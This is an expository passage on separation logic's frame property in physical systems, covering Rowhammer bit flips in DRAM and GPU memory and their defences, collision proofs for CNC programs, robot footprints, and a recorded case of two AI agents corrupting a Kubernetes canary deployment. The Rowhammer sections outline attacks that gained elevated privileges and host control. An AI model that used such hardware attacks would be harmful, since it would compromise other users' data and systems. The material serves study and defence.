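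## Memory chips that disturb neighbouring cells

The proofs for memory commands use a model in which a cell is an address with a value that changes only when a command changes it. Nearly all computers implement this model with DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) chips. On many of these chips, a program that only reads its own data can change another program's data. The frame rule is still a theorem about the model, but it holds on a real machine only if the hardware keeps cells from interfering with each other.

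### How a cell keeps its value

A DRAM cell consists of a capacitor, which stores charge, and a transistor, which serves as a switch. Each cell stores one bit, represented by whether its capacitor is full or empty. The cells form a grid, in which a wire called the wordline controls the switches in each row and a wire called the bitline connects the cells in each column. To read from a row, the chip raises the voltage on its wordline, which opens the row and lets its cells release their charge onto the bitlines. Reading destroys the stored data, so the chip immediately writes it back.

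The charge also leaks away by itself. Kim, Daly and colleagues explain in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (2014) that the DDR3 standard for memory chips guarantees a cell's value for only 64 milliseconds. Within that time, the memory controller has to refresh every row by opening it and restoring its full charge. Memory modules then in use spent 1.4 to 4.5% of their time being refreshed. A proof that assumes an untouched cell keeps its value therefore relies on hardware that rewrites the cell at least 15 times a second.

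### Bit flips in rows the program never addressed

Each time a row opens and closes, the voltage change on its wordline slightly speeds up the leakage from cells in nearby rows. If a row opens often enough between two refreshes, a nearby cell may lose so much charge that its value flips, which is called the Rowhammer effect.

Chip makers had known about interference between cells since the Intel 1103, the first commercial DRAM chip, and Intel filed patent applications on "row hammer" in 2012. But according to *Retrospective* (Mutlu, 2023), written by one of its authors, the 2014 paper was the first scientific and detailed characterization of the effect. The team tested 129 modules from three manufacturers and produced errors in 110 of them, including all those from 2012 and 2013. As few as 139,000 accesses to a row caused errors, and more than a million accesses fit in a 64-millisecond interval.

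Most rows disturbed no more than two others, probably their immediate physical neighbours. It was harder to predict which cells would flip. In ten repetitions of the same test on three modules, about three quarters of the affected cells flipped every time, but 3 to 5% flipped only once. Whether a cell flipped also depended on the values stored in other cells. Kim and colleagues estimated that a manufacturer would need several days or more to find every vulnerable cell in a module. The physics is still not fully understood. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) notes that earlier models of the mechanisms do not explain all the main experimental observations.

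### Which condition fails

Kim and colleagues list two invariants that the errors violate: a read should not modify data at any address, and a write should modify data only at the address it writes to. Both follow from the frame property.

Suppose a program C reads cell a, and opens its row often enough to disturb the next row, where cell b holds 1. The triple

{a ↦ 5} C {a ↦ 5}

is true, and the frame rule gives

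{a ↦ 5 * b ↦ 1} C {a ↦ 5 * b ↦ 1}.

On a vulnerable module, cell b may hold 0 when C finishes. C has not faulted, because it never accessed a cell missing from its state, so safety monotonicity still holds. The frame property fails, however, because the extra part of the state has changed.

This does not contradict the result that a sequence of local actions is local, because the individual reads are not local, even though a single read almost never flips a bit. The physical state includes the charge in the cells as well as their values. Two memories can hold the same values but differ in charge, so that one more read flips a bit in one but not the other. If we include charge in the state, every read breaks the frame property, because it drains the neighbouring cells a little. If we leave charge out, we have to describe a read as an action that occasionally flips a neighbour, and that action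 isn't local either.

No proof about the program could reveal this, because such a proof takes the meaning of each command from a model that does not include charge, rows or distance between addresses. The same proven program may corrupt data on one of the 110 vulnerable modules and run correctly on one of the other 19. Checking the proof by computer does not help, since the checker confirms only that the conclusion follows from the model.

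A prover who knew about the effect could enlarge the footprint, so that a command reading cell a must also own the neighbouring rows. But the prover cannot tell from the program's addresses which rows those are, because manufacturers decide which physical row each row address refers to, and they replace faulty rows with spares that may be far away. The prover could instead make the specification conditional, so that reads are local as long as no row opens more than a certain number of times between refreshes of its neighbours. A single program can hardly guarantee this for all the others, but hardware can try to enforce it.

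### Current memory, including graphics cards

The minimum number of openings that causes a flip has fallen sharply. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites measurements of 139,000 for DDR3, 10,000 for its successor DDR4 and 4,800 for LPDDR4, a low-power type. *JENGA* (2026) explains that smaller cells store less charge and are more susceptible to leakage and interference.

Since DDR4, chips have included a defence called target row refresh, which looks for rows that are opened unusually often and refreshes their neighbours. It can track only a limited number of rows, and researchers have repeatedly got around it. In 2025, a team from ETH Zurich and Google presented Phoenix, an attack on DDR5, the generation after DDR4. It flipped bits in all 15 SK Hynix modules they tested, as Antipov (2026) reports in *Безопасность за чужой счёт. AMD замедлила DDR5 ради защиты от гипотетической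 атаки*. On an ordinary PC with default settings, Phoenix obtained elevated privileges in 109 seconds. The team did not test other makers' modules, and SecurityWeek reports that they warned against assuming those are safe. No Rowhammer attacks have been confirmed outside research.

It is unclear how many computers are vulnerable. In the first large-scale survey, *FlippyRAM*, Heckel, Fiedler and colleagues (2026) used an automated test to collect 1,006 datasets from 822 systems, and found bit flips in 12.5% of the datasets. They consider this an underestimate because their tools have several limitations, and overcoming any one of them could double the number of systems found to be susceptible.

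Graphics processors, which run most AI models, have their own types of memory. *GPUHammer* was the first to demonstrate the effect on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. It produced only eight bit flips, but a single flip could reduce the accuracy of image-recognition networks by 56 to 80%. A network stores what it has learned as numbers called weights, and the flip changed the top bit of a weight's exponent. In the 16-bit format these networks used, changing that bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical weight by 65,536.

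A year later, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, caused 72,000 to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation cards with error correction switched off. They saw none on the newer cards they tested that use the same type of memory, or on cards with HBM, the stacked memory in data-centre processors such as NVIDIA's A100 and H100. HBM may still be vulnerable, because laboratory tests have disturbed cells in an older version, HBM2.

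### What it costs to restore locality

Refreshing all rows more often gives each cell less time to lose charge. Kim and colleagues calculated that the refresh interval for one of their worst modules would have to shrink from 64 to 8.2 milliseconds, and refreshing would then take up 11 to 35% of the memory's time. Tripling the refresh rate is enough to stop the Phoenix attack, but causes a slowdown of 8.4%.

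AMD chose a different refresh scheme for its Ryzen processors and made it the default in recent firmware. The new scheme can reduce performance, though Antipov cites no measurements, and it can make manually tuned memory unstable. Owners who switch back to the old mode may regain speed, but they lose some of the protection that the frame property depends on.

It is cheaper to refresh only the rows in danger. The 2014 paper proposed that whenever a row closes, the controller should refresh one of its two neighbours with a small probability p. The chance that a given neighbour receives no such refresh while the row closes N times is

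(1 − p/2)ᴺ.

With p = 0.001 and N = 100,000, this is about 2 × 10⁻²². Even with p five times as large, simulated programs ran only 0.2% slower on average. But the protection depends on N, the number of openings the chip can tolerate. With N = 4,800 and the same p, the chance is about 9%, and p would have to be about twenty times larger to restore the original margin. N must also be measured correctly. Olgun, Bostancı and colleagues (2026) point out in *DiscoRD* that state-of-the-art defences rely on this measured threshold.

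The DDR5 standard now includes a more exact method called per-row activation counting, which gives every row its own counter. When a counter reaches a set limit, the chip alerts the memory controller, which pauses normal traffic so the chip can refresh the threatened rows. The team behind Phoenix expects such counters to stop Rowhammer completely. However, the chip has to update a counter every time it closes a row, which adds 20 nanoseconds to the closing time, according to *Per-Row Activation Counting on Real Hardware* (2025). *From Fleet to Lab* (2026) reports an average slowdown of 8.4% even without an attack, and notes that the feature is optional in DDR5. Keeping the counters in a separate part of the chip reduces the slowdown but can raise energy use by more than 10%, according to *CnC-PRAC* (2025).

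The counters protect the contents of other programs' memory, but not its speed. *Loaded Dice* (2026) states that each refresh command after an alert stalls the whole memory channel for 350 nanoseconds, so one program's accesses can delay another's. *JENGA* exploits such countermeasures to disrupt systems that must respond within a predictable time. If the state includes how long a read takes, the defence itself violates the frame property.

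Error correction repairs the damage afterwards. The memory stores extra bits with each word, which typically allow it to correct one flipped bit and detect two, but three flips can pass unnoticed. On the NVIDIA workstation cards, error correction takes 6.25% of the memory and slows programs by up to 10%. NVIDIA recommends it as the main defence against Rowhammer, and it was sufficient until *GPUThor* found 387 double flips and two triple flips in the parts of memory it tested. With error correction on, an A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour, and *GPUThor* still gained full control of the host computer.

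When the card detects an error it cannot correct, it aborts every running program and needs a reset. If we count this as a fault, a program that runs safely alone can fault because a neighbour's data was damaged. Error correction then replaces a failure of the frame property with a failure of safety monotonicity.

The remaining approach is to separate cells, or the data in them, more effectively. Manufacturers can improve the insulation between cells, but packing cells closely keeps memory cheap. An operating system can also separate different programs' data, for instance by leaving unused rows between them. This works only if the system knows which rows are neighbours and the disturbance reaches only a few rows.

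The second condition no longer holds in general. Yüksel, Olgun and colleagues (2025), in *ColumnDisturb*, showed that repeatedly opening a row, or keeping it open, can also flip bits through the bitlines, which run through many rows. One row can disturb up to 3,072 others in this way, so a few empty rows offer no protection. The effect appeared in chips from all three major manufacturers and was worse in newer ones. Most of these flips take longer than the standard refresh interval of 64 milliseconds, but in one module the first came after 63.6. If such flips become common in future chips, refreshing every row often enough to prevent them would reduce the system's throughput by 42.1% and increase its energy use by 67.5%. Refreshing only the vulnerable rows would avoid roughly 70% of the lost throughput and added energy use.

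## Machine tools and robots that own regions of space

Machine tools and robots can be protected by distance, just as two programs' data can be protected by leaving empty rows between them. Two robot arms that keep to different parts of a room cannot collide. The separating conjunction can therefore divide space, and researchers have used it this way for machine tools and groups of robots. An action's footprint becomes the region the machine moves through. A prover can then establish that two regions do not overlap, but it is harder to establish that a machine and its effects stay inside its region.

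### A workspace made of cubes

A computer-controlled (CNC) machine tool shapes a block of material by moving a cutting tool through it, following a program written in G-code. The command G00 moves the tool to a new position at top speed, without cutting. G01 moves it in a straight line at a set speed and cuts whatever material is in the way. One wrong coordinate can drive the tool into the clamp that holds the block. Manufacturers usually check for such mistakes by simulating the program, which they must repeat whenever the set-up changes.

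Lee (2026), in *Separation Logic for Verifying Physical Collisions of CNC Programs*, replaces the simulation with a proof. The workspace becomes a heap of small cubes. Each address is a cube's position, given by three whole numbers, and each cube holds one of four values: Tool, Stock (the material), Environment (clamps and other fixed parts) or Empty. Since the separating conjunction requires different addresses, no state satisfies

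(c ↦ Tool) * (c ↦ Environment).

A collision is thus two claims on the same cube, which Lee calls a spatial data race.

Before the prover sees a command, a program called the parser works out which cubes the tool will pass through. If path is the set of cubes along the route and V is the shape of the tool, the swept volume is

path ⊕ V = {p + v : p ∈ path, v ∈ V},

which amounts to placing a copy of the tool at every point of the route. For a cut, the path is a line of cubes. For a rapid move, it is the whole box that has the start and the end as opposite corners, because the actual route depends on how the machine coordinates its axes. The box can be very large. If a tool the size of one cube moves from (0, 0, 0) to (100, 100, 100), a cut claims 101 cubes and a rapid move claims 1,030,301.

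The paper's example has a row of positions from 0 to 10 and a tool that fills one of them. The tool starts at 0, the stock is at 4 to 6, the clamp is at 8 and 9, and the other positions are empty. The program first commands a rapid move to 3. This sweeps 1, 2 and 3, which are empty, so the prover accepts it. The program then commands a cut to 6, which sweeps 4, 5 and 6. These positions hold stock, which a cut may enter, so the prover accepts the cut, marks them as empty and places the tool at 6. Finally, the program commands a rapid move to 9. This sweeps 7, 8 and 9, and the prover rejects it because 8 and 9 belong to the clamp. The prover only compares sets of positions and never simulates motion.

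With the frame rule, one could check the first move knowing only positions 0 to 3, then add the stock and the clamp as a frame. Lee states the rule for this purpose, but whether it is sound depends on how the paper defines the moves.

### Whether the moves are local

Lee defines each move both as a small program and as a relation between heaps. These definitions are not equivalent, although Lee presents them as if they were, and neither satisfies the locality conditions as written.

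The small program for a rapid move begins by asserting what the heap contains. For the move from 0 to 3, it asserts that position 0 holds the tool and that positions 1, 2 and 3 are empty. This assertion is true only of a heap that consists of exactly those four positions, so the assert command faults on any other heap. The move is therefore safe in the heap of four positions but faults in the full row of eleven, even though the example accepts it there. Safety monotonicity fails because adding even one empty position far from the tool makes the safe move fault.

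This is easy to fix by weakening the assertion P to P * true, which holds whenever some part of the heap satisfies P. Lee already uses "* true" in the postcondition for a whole program. Cuts are harder to fix because their assertion lists all the stock, all the empty space and the entire environment. Even in the weaker form, a cut has to own the whole workspace, which leaves nothing to frame.

The other definition relates the heap before a move to the heap after it. A rapid move faults if any cube in its path holds stock or environment. Otherwise the cubes at the destination become Tool, the rest of the path becomes Empty, and every other cube keeps its value. A cube that is missing from the heap holds neither stock nor environment, so it causes no fault. Now take the dangerous move from 6 to 9 and run it in a heap that contains only positions 6 and 7. It ends normally, with the tool at 9,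 so this triple is true:

{6 ↦ Tool * 7 ↦ Empty} G00 X9 {6 ↦ Empty * 7 ↦ Empty * 8 ↦ Empty * 9 ↦ Tool}.

Framing on the clamp lets us derive a triple in which the move into the clamp is safe. But the move faults when the clamp is in the heap, so safety monotonicity fails again. If the frame instead has empty space at 8 and 9, the move runs but changes 9 from Empty to Tool, which violates the frame property.

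We can repair this definition by making the move fault unless the heap contains every cube in the path, with the tool in the starting cubes and the others empty. For a cut, the others may also hold stock. The move is then local for the same reason that a write to memory is local. If it does not fault, the heap already contains the whole path, so adding cubes elsewhere cannot make it fault or change its result, and the move does not change the added cubes.

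The proof rule for rapid moves already has the right form, since its precondition lists every cube in the path as either tool or empty. A prover that uses only this rule will not derive the false triple. The parser also starts with a heap that lists every cube in the workspace, so none is missing. The defect matters only when someone verifies a move against part of the workspace and frames on the rest, but the frame rule is meant to allow this kind of proof.

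After the repair, the frame property still follows from how the model defines a move. The definition says that cubes outside the path keep their values, just as planning languages assume that an action changes only what its description lists. Only a trial on a real machine can show whether this is realistic, and Lee reports none. In a companion paper, *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation*, a language model writes the G-code and the prover returns a box of coordinates around any conflict so the model can route the tool elsewhere. The paper's experimental validation is still under way. The paper describes the prover's feedback as free of false positives. That cannot be right for rapid moves, because the prover rejects a move if the clamp is anywhere in the box, even if the tool would have missed it.

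### The safety margin

A real tool strays from its programmed path because the motors lag behind their commands, the spindle wobbles slightly, and the tool bends under load. Lee has the user allow for these errors, rather than modeling them, by supplying a margin ε, the number of cubes by which to enlarge the tool on every side. The margin is in effect a declared footprint. The prover can establish that the enlarged path is clear, but the proof assumes that the tool stays within it.

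The paper introduces the margin but omits it from the formula for the swept volume. *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* includes it:

path ⊕ V ⊕ B,

where B is a block of cubes that extends ε cubes from its centre in each direction. Its example of a margin is 2 millimetres. With cubes of 1 millimetre, a tool measuring 10 by 10 by 10 then grows from 1,000 cubes to 2,744. The margin also compensates for the parser's approximation of slanted cuts. The parser takes one cube for each step along the longest axis, so the real tool can clip a neighbouring cube that is not on the list.

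However, the enlarged path causes a new problem when the tool cuts. The companion paper's rule for cuts treats every cube in the enlarged path as empty afterwards. Suppose that in the row of eleven positions the margin is 1 and the tool cuts from 2 to 5. The enlarged path runs from 1 to 6, so the model records all the stock as gone, although the tool never reached position 6. The program then calls for a rapid move from 5 to 6, whose enlarged path runs from 4 to 7. The prover accepts the move because the model records that path as empty. On a real machine, the tool would hit the remaining metal at full speed.

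The rule uses one set of cubes both to avoid collisions and to record which material has been removed. Avoiding collisions requires including every cube the tool might enter, but some of those cubes may still contain material afterwards. A sound rule could require the enlarged path to be free of obstacles but mark as empty only the cubes that the tool is certain to have cut.

### Two tools in one workspace

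Lee also applies the concurrency rule to machines with several tools. Each tool owns a region, and two tools may run at the same time if their regions are disjoint. To pass a part from one to the other, they share a hand-off zone protected by a lock. The assertion is that the zone is empty whenever neither tool holds the lock. In the example, the first tool enters the zone, drops off a workpiece and withdraws. The zone then contains the workpiece, so the assertion is false and the tool could not release the lock. The assertion would have to allow the zone to be either empty or holding a part.

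Outside such zones, a tool keeps its region for as long as the concurrent commands run. The rule therefore does not allow two paths to cross, even if the tools would pass the crossing ten seconds apart. Avoiding this restriction requires footprints that change over time.

### A cart and two arms

*Multiparty Motion Coordination* (Majumdar, Yoshida and Zufferey, 2020) had introduced such footprints six years earlier, for groups of robots that move and exchange messages. In its main example, a cart shuttles between a red arm and a green arm. When the cart chooses the green arm, it sends a message that it is coming, drives over, waits while the arm picks up an object, and drives back. Meanwhile, the red arm does its own work.

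The specification of each motion includes a precondition and a postcondition, as in a Hoare triple, and also a footprint that may depend on the time t since the motion began. Two robots may move at once if

FP₁(t) ∩ FP₂(t) = ∅

at every moment t until the motion ends. They may therefore use the same place at different times. The green arm, for instance, can work in the space above the floor until the cart needs it. As the cart approaches, the arm has to keep above a height that rises at a constant speed until it equals the height of the cart. Suppose the cart starts from rest 2 metres from the arm's space and can accelerate by at most 1 metre per second squared. It then needs at least 2 seconds to get there. If the cart is 40 centimetres high, it is enough for the arm to rise by 20 centimetres per second. The swept volumes of the two motions overlap, but the footprints at any one moment do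 not.

This gain depends on timing, because the proof no longer applies if the cart arrives early. A robot that owns its whole swept volume can safely be early or late.

### Time as a resource that everyone shares

A memory command leaves the frame exactly as it was, but the cart cannot, because the red arm keeps moving and ends up in a different position by the time the cart finishes driving. For robots, "unchanged" has to mean that the rest of the world does what it would have done anyway.

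A robot cannot take a private share of time as it can of space. If the cart drives for four seconds, four seconds pass for both arms. In the system of Majumdar and colleagues, robots that move together must therefore move for the same length of time, and whenever one switches to another motion, every other robot in the group must send or receive a message before the next joint motion begins. Without a way to separate the robots, the cart would have to notify the red arm each time it coordinated with the green one.

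The separating conjunction removes these messages. It splits the robots into two groups. The groups must not exchange messages, no motion in one may depend on physical quantities controlled by the other, and their footprints must be disjoint at all times. Each group can then follow its own schedule until the protocol brings them together again. The groups still share a clock, but neither has to do anything about it in the meantime.

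The system also has no counterpart to disposing of a memory cell. Its programs have no final command, because a robot that has finished its work stays idle and continues to occupy its space.

### Motions that affect each other

If an arm sits on top of a cart, the arm's weight and position affect how the cart moves, so no division of space can put the two robots in separate groups. Majumdar and colleagues handle such coupled motions with assume-guarantee reasoning. They specify what each motion assumes about its physical inputs and what it guarantees about its own behaviour. For example, the arm might guarantee to keep its movements within certain limits and the cart might guarantee a limit on its acceleration, with each assuming the other's guarantee.

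Each robot's guarantee depends on the other's, so the proof avoids circularity by reasoning forward in time. If both guarantees have held up to some moment, each robot's assumption has held too, so neither robot can be the first to break its guarantee. This works only if each robot can continue under every input that its assumption allows. Otherwise a specification could count as safe merely because time in the model had stopped.

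The surroundings can be included in the same way, as a participant called the environment. It might guarantee, for example, that disturbances to the cart's acceleration stay between −1 and 1, or that moving obstacles stay within a speed limit. The final result is conditional on these guarantees, and the researchers state that no formal method can prove correctness in an arbitrary environment. The frame rule for memory requires much less, since the frame only has to be separate.

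### What separation does to the cost of a proof

An automatic solver checks the conditions on footprints and contracts. Majumdar and colleagues compared their system with one that all three of them had published with another colleague in 2019, which has no separating conjunction. In a test with carts that drive back and forth in parallel lanes, the time needed for verification grew linearly with the number of carts. The 2019 system quickly reached the limit of 200 seconds. They also verified four tasks for an arm on a cart and, in some cases, a second cart:

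| Task | Checking motions, 2019 system | Checking motions, 2020 system | Length of protocol specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch an object | over 3,600 s | 7 s | 22 lines, then 42 |
| Hand over an object between carts | 2,224 s | 70 s | 14 lines, then 26 |
| Move around each other | 599 s | 203 s | 15 lines, then 17 |
| Pass under an obstacle | 187 s | 114 s | 21 lines, then 65 |

The largest difference, in the first task, comes partly from two of the solver's 217 queries, which were still unfinished after an hour, perhaps because of a bug in the solver. The other 215 took 134 seconds in total. The systems also treat time differently, since in the 2019 version every motion has a fixed duration and all robots synchronise after each step. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of the separating conjunction, but the results for the parallel lanes, where the carts do not interact,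 suggest that the conjunction accounts for much of the gain.

A person has to divide the available space among the robots by hand each time they split up, which is why the specifications are longer. In the largest example, a cart carries objects from a producer to a sensor and then to one of two arms. Checking the motions took about 40 minutes even with separation. The researchers did not try this example with the 2019 system.

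The work on carts, unlike the work on machine tools, includes experiments with physical robots, although people stood in for the producer and the sensor. The carts could not measure their position and estimated it from their wheel movements, so their error grew as they drove and would eventually exceed any fixed margin. The researchers corrected the carts' positions by hand at the end of each round.

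### Regions of space in recent robotics

More recent work on fleets of robots keeps the idea of owning a region but mostly doesn't use separation logic. *Spatiotemporal and Multi-Robot Motion Planning on Graphs of Space-Time Convex Sets* (2026) treats time as an extra dimension. A robot's planned motion occupies a region of space-time, and the planner removes that region from what is available to other robots. In *Fixed-Haven Reservation for Online Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery in Dense Warehouses* (2026), each working robot reserves its complete route, including the way back to its own parking space, which no other robot may ever enter, so it always has somewhere to go without needing further permission.

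Unlike these methods, *R3R* (2025) does not need a record of all reservations. Each robot checks its plan only against robots within communication range, and a limit on how far any plan may extend rules out collisions with the rest. As with the frame rule, a robot can ignore whatever is outside a boundary without knowing what is there. But this is safe only if every robot, including the distant ones, follows the rules, whereas a memory command is local regardless of what other commands do.

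*Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Eder, Emmanouil and colleagues, 2026) describes the most ambitious of these projects, in which AI coding agents wrote and revised the software that directs a warehouse fleet, testing each version in simulation. After a week, their software completed 58.9% more orders than the proprietary software of the warehouse company KNAPP on a simulated version of a real layout. Two motions conflict if their swept volumes overlap in three dimensions. This rule catches conflicts that a simple grid misses, such as when a wide vehicle swings into the next corridor as it turns. A moving robot keeps its claim to the space until it arrives. This wastes space compared with a claim that changes on a schedule, but the claim stays valid if the robot runs late.

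Eder and colleagues proved that, under stated assumptions, the robots never collide and eventually complete every accepted goal that nobody withdraws or replaces. The second guarantee matters because if two robots block each other forever, their run never ends and so satisfies any postcondition. Such blocking occurred in an experiment in *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026), where two arms carried blocks along crossing lines and each gave way to the other. They stopped after 25 seconds and had not finished after 150. They completed the task when a rule gave one arm priority.

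### What a region of space leaves out

The four values in Lee's heap record what occupies a cube, but not its temperature or whether it is shaking. Two tools that never share a cube may still stand on the same metal base. A metre of steel grows by about 0.12 millimetres when it warms by 10 degrees, so heat from one tool's work can shift the other tool slightly. A margin of 2 millimetres is easily enough to prevent a collision, but the second tool now cuts in the wrong place, which ruins a part that must be accurate to a hundredth of a millimetre. A larger margin would not help, because it only keeps the tools from touching.

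Vibration is similar. The movement is usually small enough to fit inside a margin, but it may mark a surface that another tool is finishing. If the specification requires only that nothing collides, one can leave temperature and vibration out of the state and allow for them in the margin. If it also covers the dimensions of the finished part, they have to be in the state, and then almost every cut affects the whole machine a little, just as every read drains a little charge from neighbouring memory cells. Assume-guarantee contracts suit this case better than margins. For example, one tool's contract could guarantee that it warms the base by no more than two degrees, and the other's could assume this.

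A dropped part can bounce or roll out of the space directly below the gripper. That space could belong to the gripper's footprint, but a margin that covered every place the part could reach might take up much of the floor. Warehouses therefore tend to deal with drops when they happen. European standards require an emergency stop on every driverless industrial truck, and *No Need to Stop the Fleet* (Ogorelysheva, Howar and Chen, 2026) reports that one fallen object or faulty robot can in practice halt an entire fleet. Stopping the fleet avoids a collision, but it also extends the effect of the accident to robots that were nowhere near it.

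They propose to fence off only the affected area, which they call a dead zone. In the simplest version, robots whose planned routes miss the zone continue as before, while those whose routes enter it drive in and stop. Robots already inside stay there, since they may be out of control. In a second version, robots far enough away go around the zone anticlockwise and then rejoin their routes. Ogorelysheva and colleagues proved that these robots do not collide and that their delay is bounded, as long as all robots keep a minimum distance from each other. The proof covers zones of less than 1% of the floor and begins when the system announces the zone. It does not cover the time before anyone has noticed the object, or collisions inside the zone.

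People are the hardest case, because they respond to what the robots do. A margin can allow for their speed. If an arm needs half a second to stop and a person can cover 1.6 metres in a second, the arm has to begin stopping when the person is 0.8 metres away, plus the distance the arm travels while it brakes. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* similarly measures safety by the smallest distance between robot and person and by how long they were too close.

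Such a margin protects the person from that arm, but the arm can still affect the rest of the room without leaving its region. Someone startled by the arm may step back into the path of a cart. The cart's margin can prevent an injury if it allows for people who move suddenly, but the cart has to brake, and whatever was waiting for it will be late. A larger region around the arm would not have contained this effect, because it reached the cart through the person's decision to step back.

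## AI agents changing a live server cluster

AI agents that share a computer system can affect each other through what they read. For example, one agent reads a setting, another changes it, and the first then copies the old value to a place the second never checks. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records such a case on a live server cluster. The paper's system for preventing this, also called CoAgent, needs a footprint for every tool call. Somebody has to declare the footprint because the call itself does not reveal it.

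### A repair and a copy

The cluster ran Kubernetes, software that manages programs across a group of servers. Each program starts from an image, a package containing its code and everything the code needs. A record called a deployment specifies which image to run and how many copies.

A faulty update had left three deployments, named geo, profile and reservation, on the wrong image. Agent A had to find every affected deployment and restore the right image. This task came from AIOpsLab, a Microsoft Research collection of maintenance tasks on live services. Agent B's separate job was to prepare a canary release of geo, a trial deployment that would later receive a small share of real traffic. B was to read geo's current image and create a deployment named geo-canary with the same image but no running copies yet.

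In the measured run, A listed the deployments and found the three with the wrong image. After 4.5 seconds B read geo's image, which was still the bad one, and at 6.1 seconds it used that image to create the canary. At 8.2 seconds A repaired the three deployments it had found. A's closing check showed the canary, but A decided it was not part of the incident. Both agents reported success, although the canary still had the bad image. Because the canary had no copies running, it would trigger no alarm until the next release sent it traffic.

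Running the agents one after the other, in either order, avoids the problem. If A goes first, B copies the repaired image. If B goes first, A finds four wrong deployments and repairs them all. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the interleaving caused the problem and that no stronger model would have acted differently. The second claim seems overstated, since A saw the canary in its closing check and could have looked at its image. However, a more careful agent could still have missed the canary if B had created it just after the check.

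### Why separate writes were not enough

A wrote to three existing deployments and B created a new one, so they never wrote to the same object. Some systems rely on this kind of separation. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, for instance, prompts the agents in a team to work on different sets of files. A rule requiring agents to write to different objects would have allowed this run.

Separation logic's concurrency rule would not have applied to A and B running in parallel, because a command's footprint includes what it reads. The rule requires a prover to split the state into one part for A and another for B, but A needs geo's image to change it and B needs the same image to read it. Fractional permissions would let both agents read the image, but an agent needs the whole permission to write to it.

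The agents also overlap on the list of deployments. A's search depends on which deployments exist and which do not, so its footprint includes the complete list, just as the test for cell 40 needs a record of whether that cell exists. B changes the list by creating the canary.

Let R₁ and W₁ be the objects that one agent reads and writes, and R₂ and W₂ those of the other. The agents can run side by side without conflict if

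W₁ ∩ (R₂ ∪ W₂) = ∅ and W₂ ∩ (R₁ ∪ W₁) = ∅.

Lyu and colleagues define a conflict between two tool calls in the same way. Here W₁ ∩ W₂ is empty, but A writes the image that B reads, and B writes the list that A reads. Either overlap alone would be harmless. With both, B reads the old image, as it would if B went first, and A's list lacks the canary, as it would if A went first, so no serial order produces both results.

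This incident could have happened without any tool call violating the frame property. Each call read or changed what it named, and the mistake stayed within the two agents' combined footprints. Locality limits the effects of a sequence of calls to the resources those calls use, but calls that use the same resources can still be unsafe to interleave.

A prover could still verify a parallel run by putting the shared objects under a lock, but what this proves depends on the lock's assertion. If the assertion is only that geo has some image, the agents' actions may interleave freely, but the prover can conclude only that the canary has some image that geo once had. To prove that the two images agree, the prover has to include their agreement in the assertion. B must then hold the lock from reading the image until it has created the canary, and if A repairs geo, it must also repair the canary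 before releasing the lock.

### How a tool call gets its footprint

A memory command names the cells it needs, and a database statement can be separated into what it reads and what it writes. According to Lyu and colleagues, the footprint of a tool call can't be derived this way, because its effects can extend beyond the arguments it names. Their example is kubectl apply, which submits a description of the desired state of part of a Kubernetes cluster. Programs called controllers repeatedly compare such descriptions with what is running and act to remove any difference, a cycle known as the reconciliation loop.

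Suppose an agent raises the number of copies of geo from two to five. The command names one deployment and changes one number in its record. A controller then arranges for three more copies to start on whichever servers have room, and these copies take up memory that other programs might have needed. Much of this happens after the command has returned, so under the frame rule it would belong in the controller's specification. Someone deciding whether to let an agent use the command still has to consider these effects.

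The example is also relevant to safety monotonicity. If other deployments have already filled the servers, the command still changes the record and returns normally, but the new copies have to wait for room. So if the purpose was to have five copies running, the call can fail because of something in the frame.

Watching the agents' traffic does not reveal everything they read. Lyu and colleagues cite a system called S-Bus that uses each agent's web requests to reconstruct what it has read. In S-Bus's own measurements on a set of programming tasks, 74% of the reads did not appear in those requests.

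CoAgent therefore relies on declared footprints. Whoever registers a tool states which objects a call reads and writes, whether each write replaces the old value or builds on it, and, where possible, how to undo the write. The objects form a tree that includes both units the system already names, such as files, and abstract groupings, such as a whole cluster, so a footprint can be broad or narrow. Declaring the whole cluster for every kubectl apply would cover the reconciliation loop, but any two such calls would then conflict. Declaring a single deployment allows more parallel work but omits what the controllers do elsewhere.

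Agents usually act through bash, a command line that can do almost anything on a computer. A bash command has no declared footprint, so CoAgent does not let its working agents use bash on the cluster. Writing a tool by hand for every action would take more effort than parallel work saves, so CoAgent assigns the job to another AI agent, the ToolSmith, which may read anything in the cluster but change nothing. A working agent that lacks a tool sends the ToolSmith a description of what it needs, or the bash command it would have run. The ToolSmith marks what the command reads and writes, adds a way to undo it, and returns a tool. The declared footprint is therefore often a language model's estimate of what a command will touch.

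### What the guarantee rests on

Every call passes through software that sits between the agents and the cluster. A working agent fills in named slots, and the software assembles the request and ties each slot to a declared object. An agent with a tool for changing the image of one deployment cannot use it to delete another deployment. The software thus keeps each request within the declaration, but it does not control what the cluster does in response.

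CoAgent's guarantee is that the agents' work ends as if they had run one at a time, in an order fixed at launch. The proof makes three assumptions:

1. Each agent would succeed if it ran alone from a suitable starting state.
2. Every action on shared state goes through a registered tool and stays inside the tool's declared footprint, and an agent takes in any notice it has received before acting again.
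3. An agent that receives a notice correctly works out which of its actions it has to redo.

The second assumption takes the place of locality. For memory commands, locality is a theorem about the model, but here it has to be assumed, and the request slots only partly enforce it. The paper measures how often the third assumption fails in its experiments, but reports no test of whether effects stayed inside the declared footprints.

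When an agent writes to an object that a later agent in the order has already read, the software sends the later agent a notice with the new value. In a repeat of the canary incident, with A first in the order, B received such a notice after A repaired geo. B read the image again, changed the canary's image with one call, and left the rest of its work unchanged. B finished 6.4 seconds after A's repair.

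The notices depend entirely on the declarations. If B's tool for reading geo's image had not declared that read, B would have received no notice. Agents also receive no notice when a controller changes an object that no tool has declared, so the change may spoil an agent's plan undetected.

An agent that receives a notice doesn't have to change what it is doing. If another agent has added a line to a log file that the first agent read earlier, the first agent can carry on, provided nothing in its plan depended on that line. Context-aware separation logic also tolerates changes in the surroundings, but it requires a proof that the fact relied on stays true, whereas the agent relies on a language model's judgment of whether the change matters.

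### Changes that the system can and cannot undo

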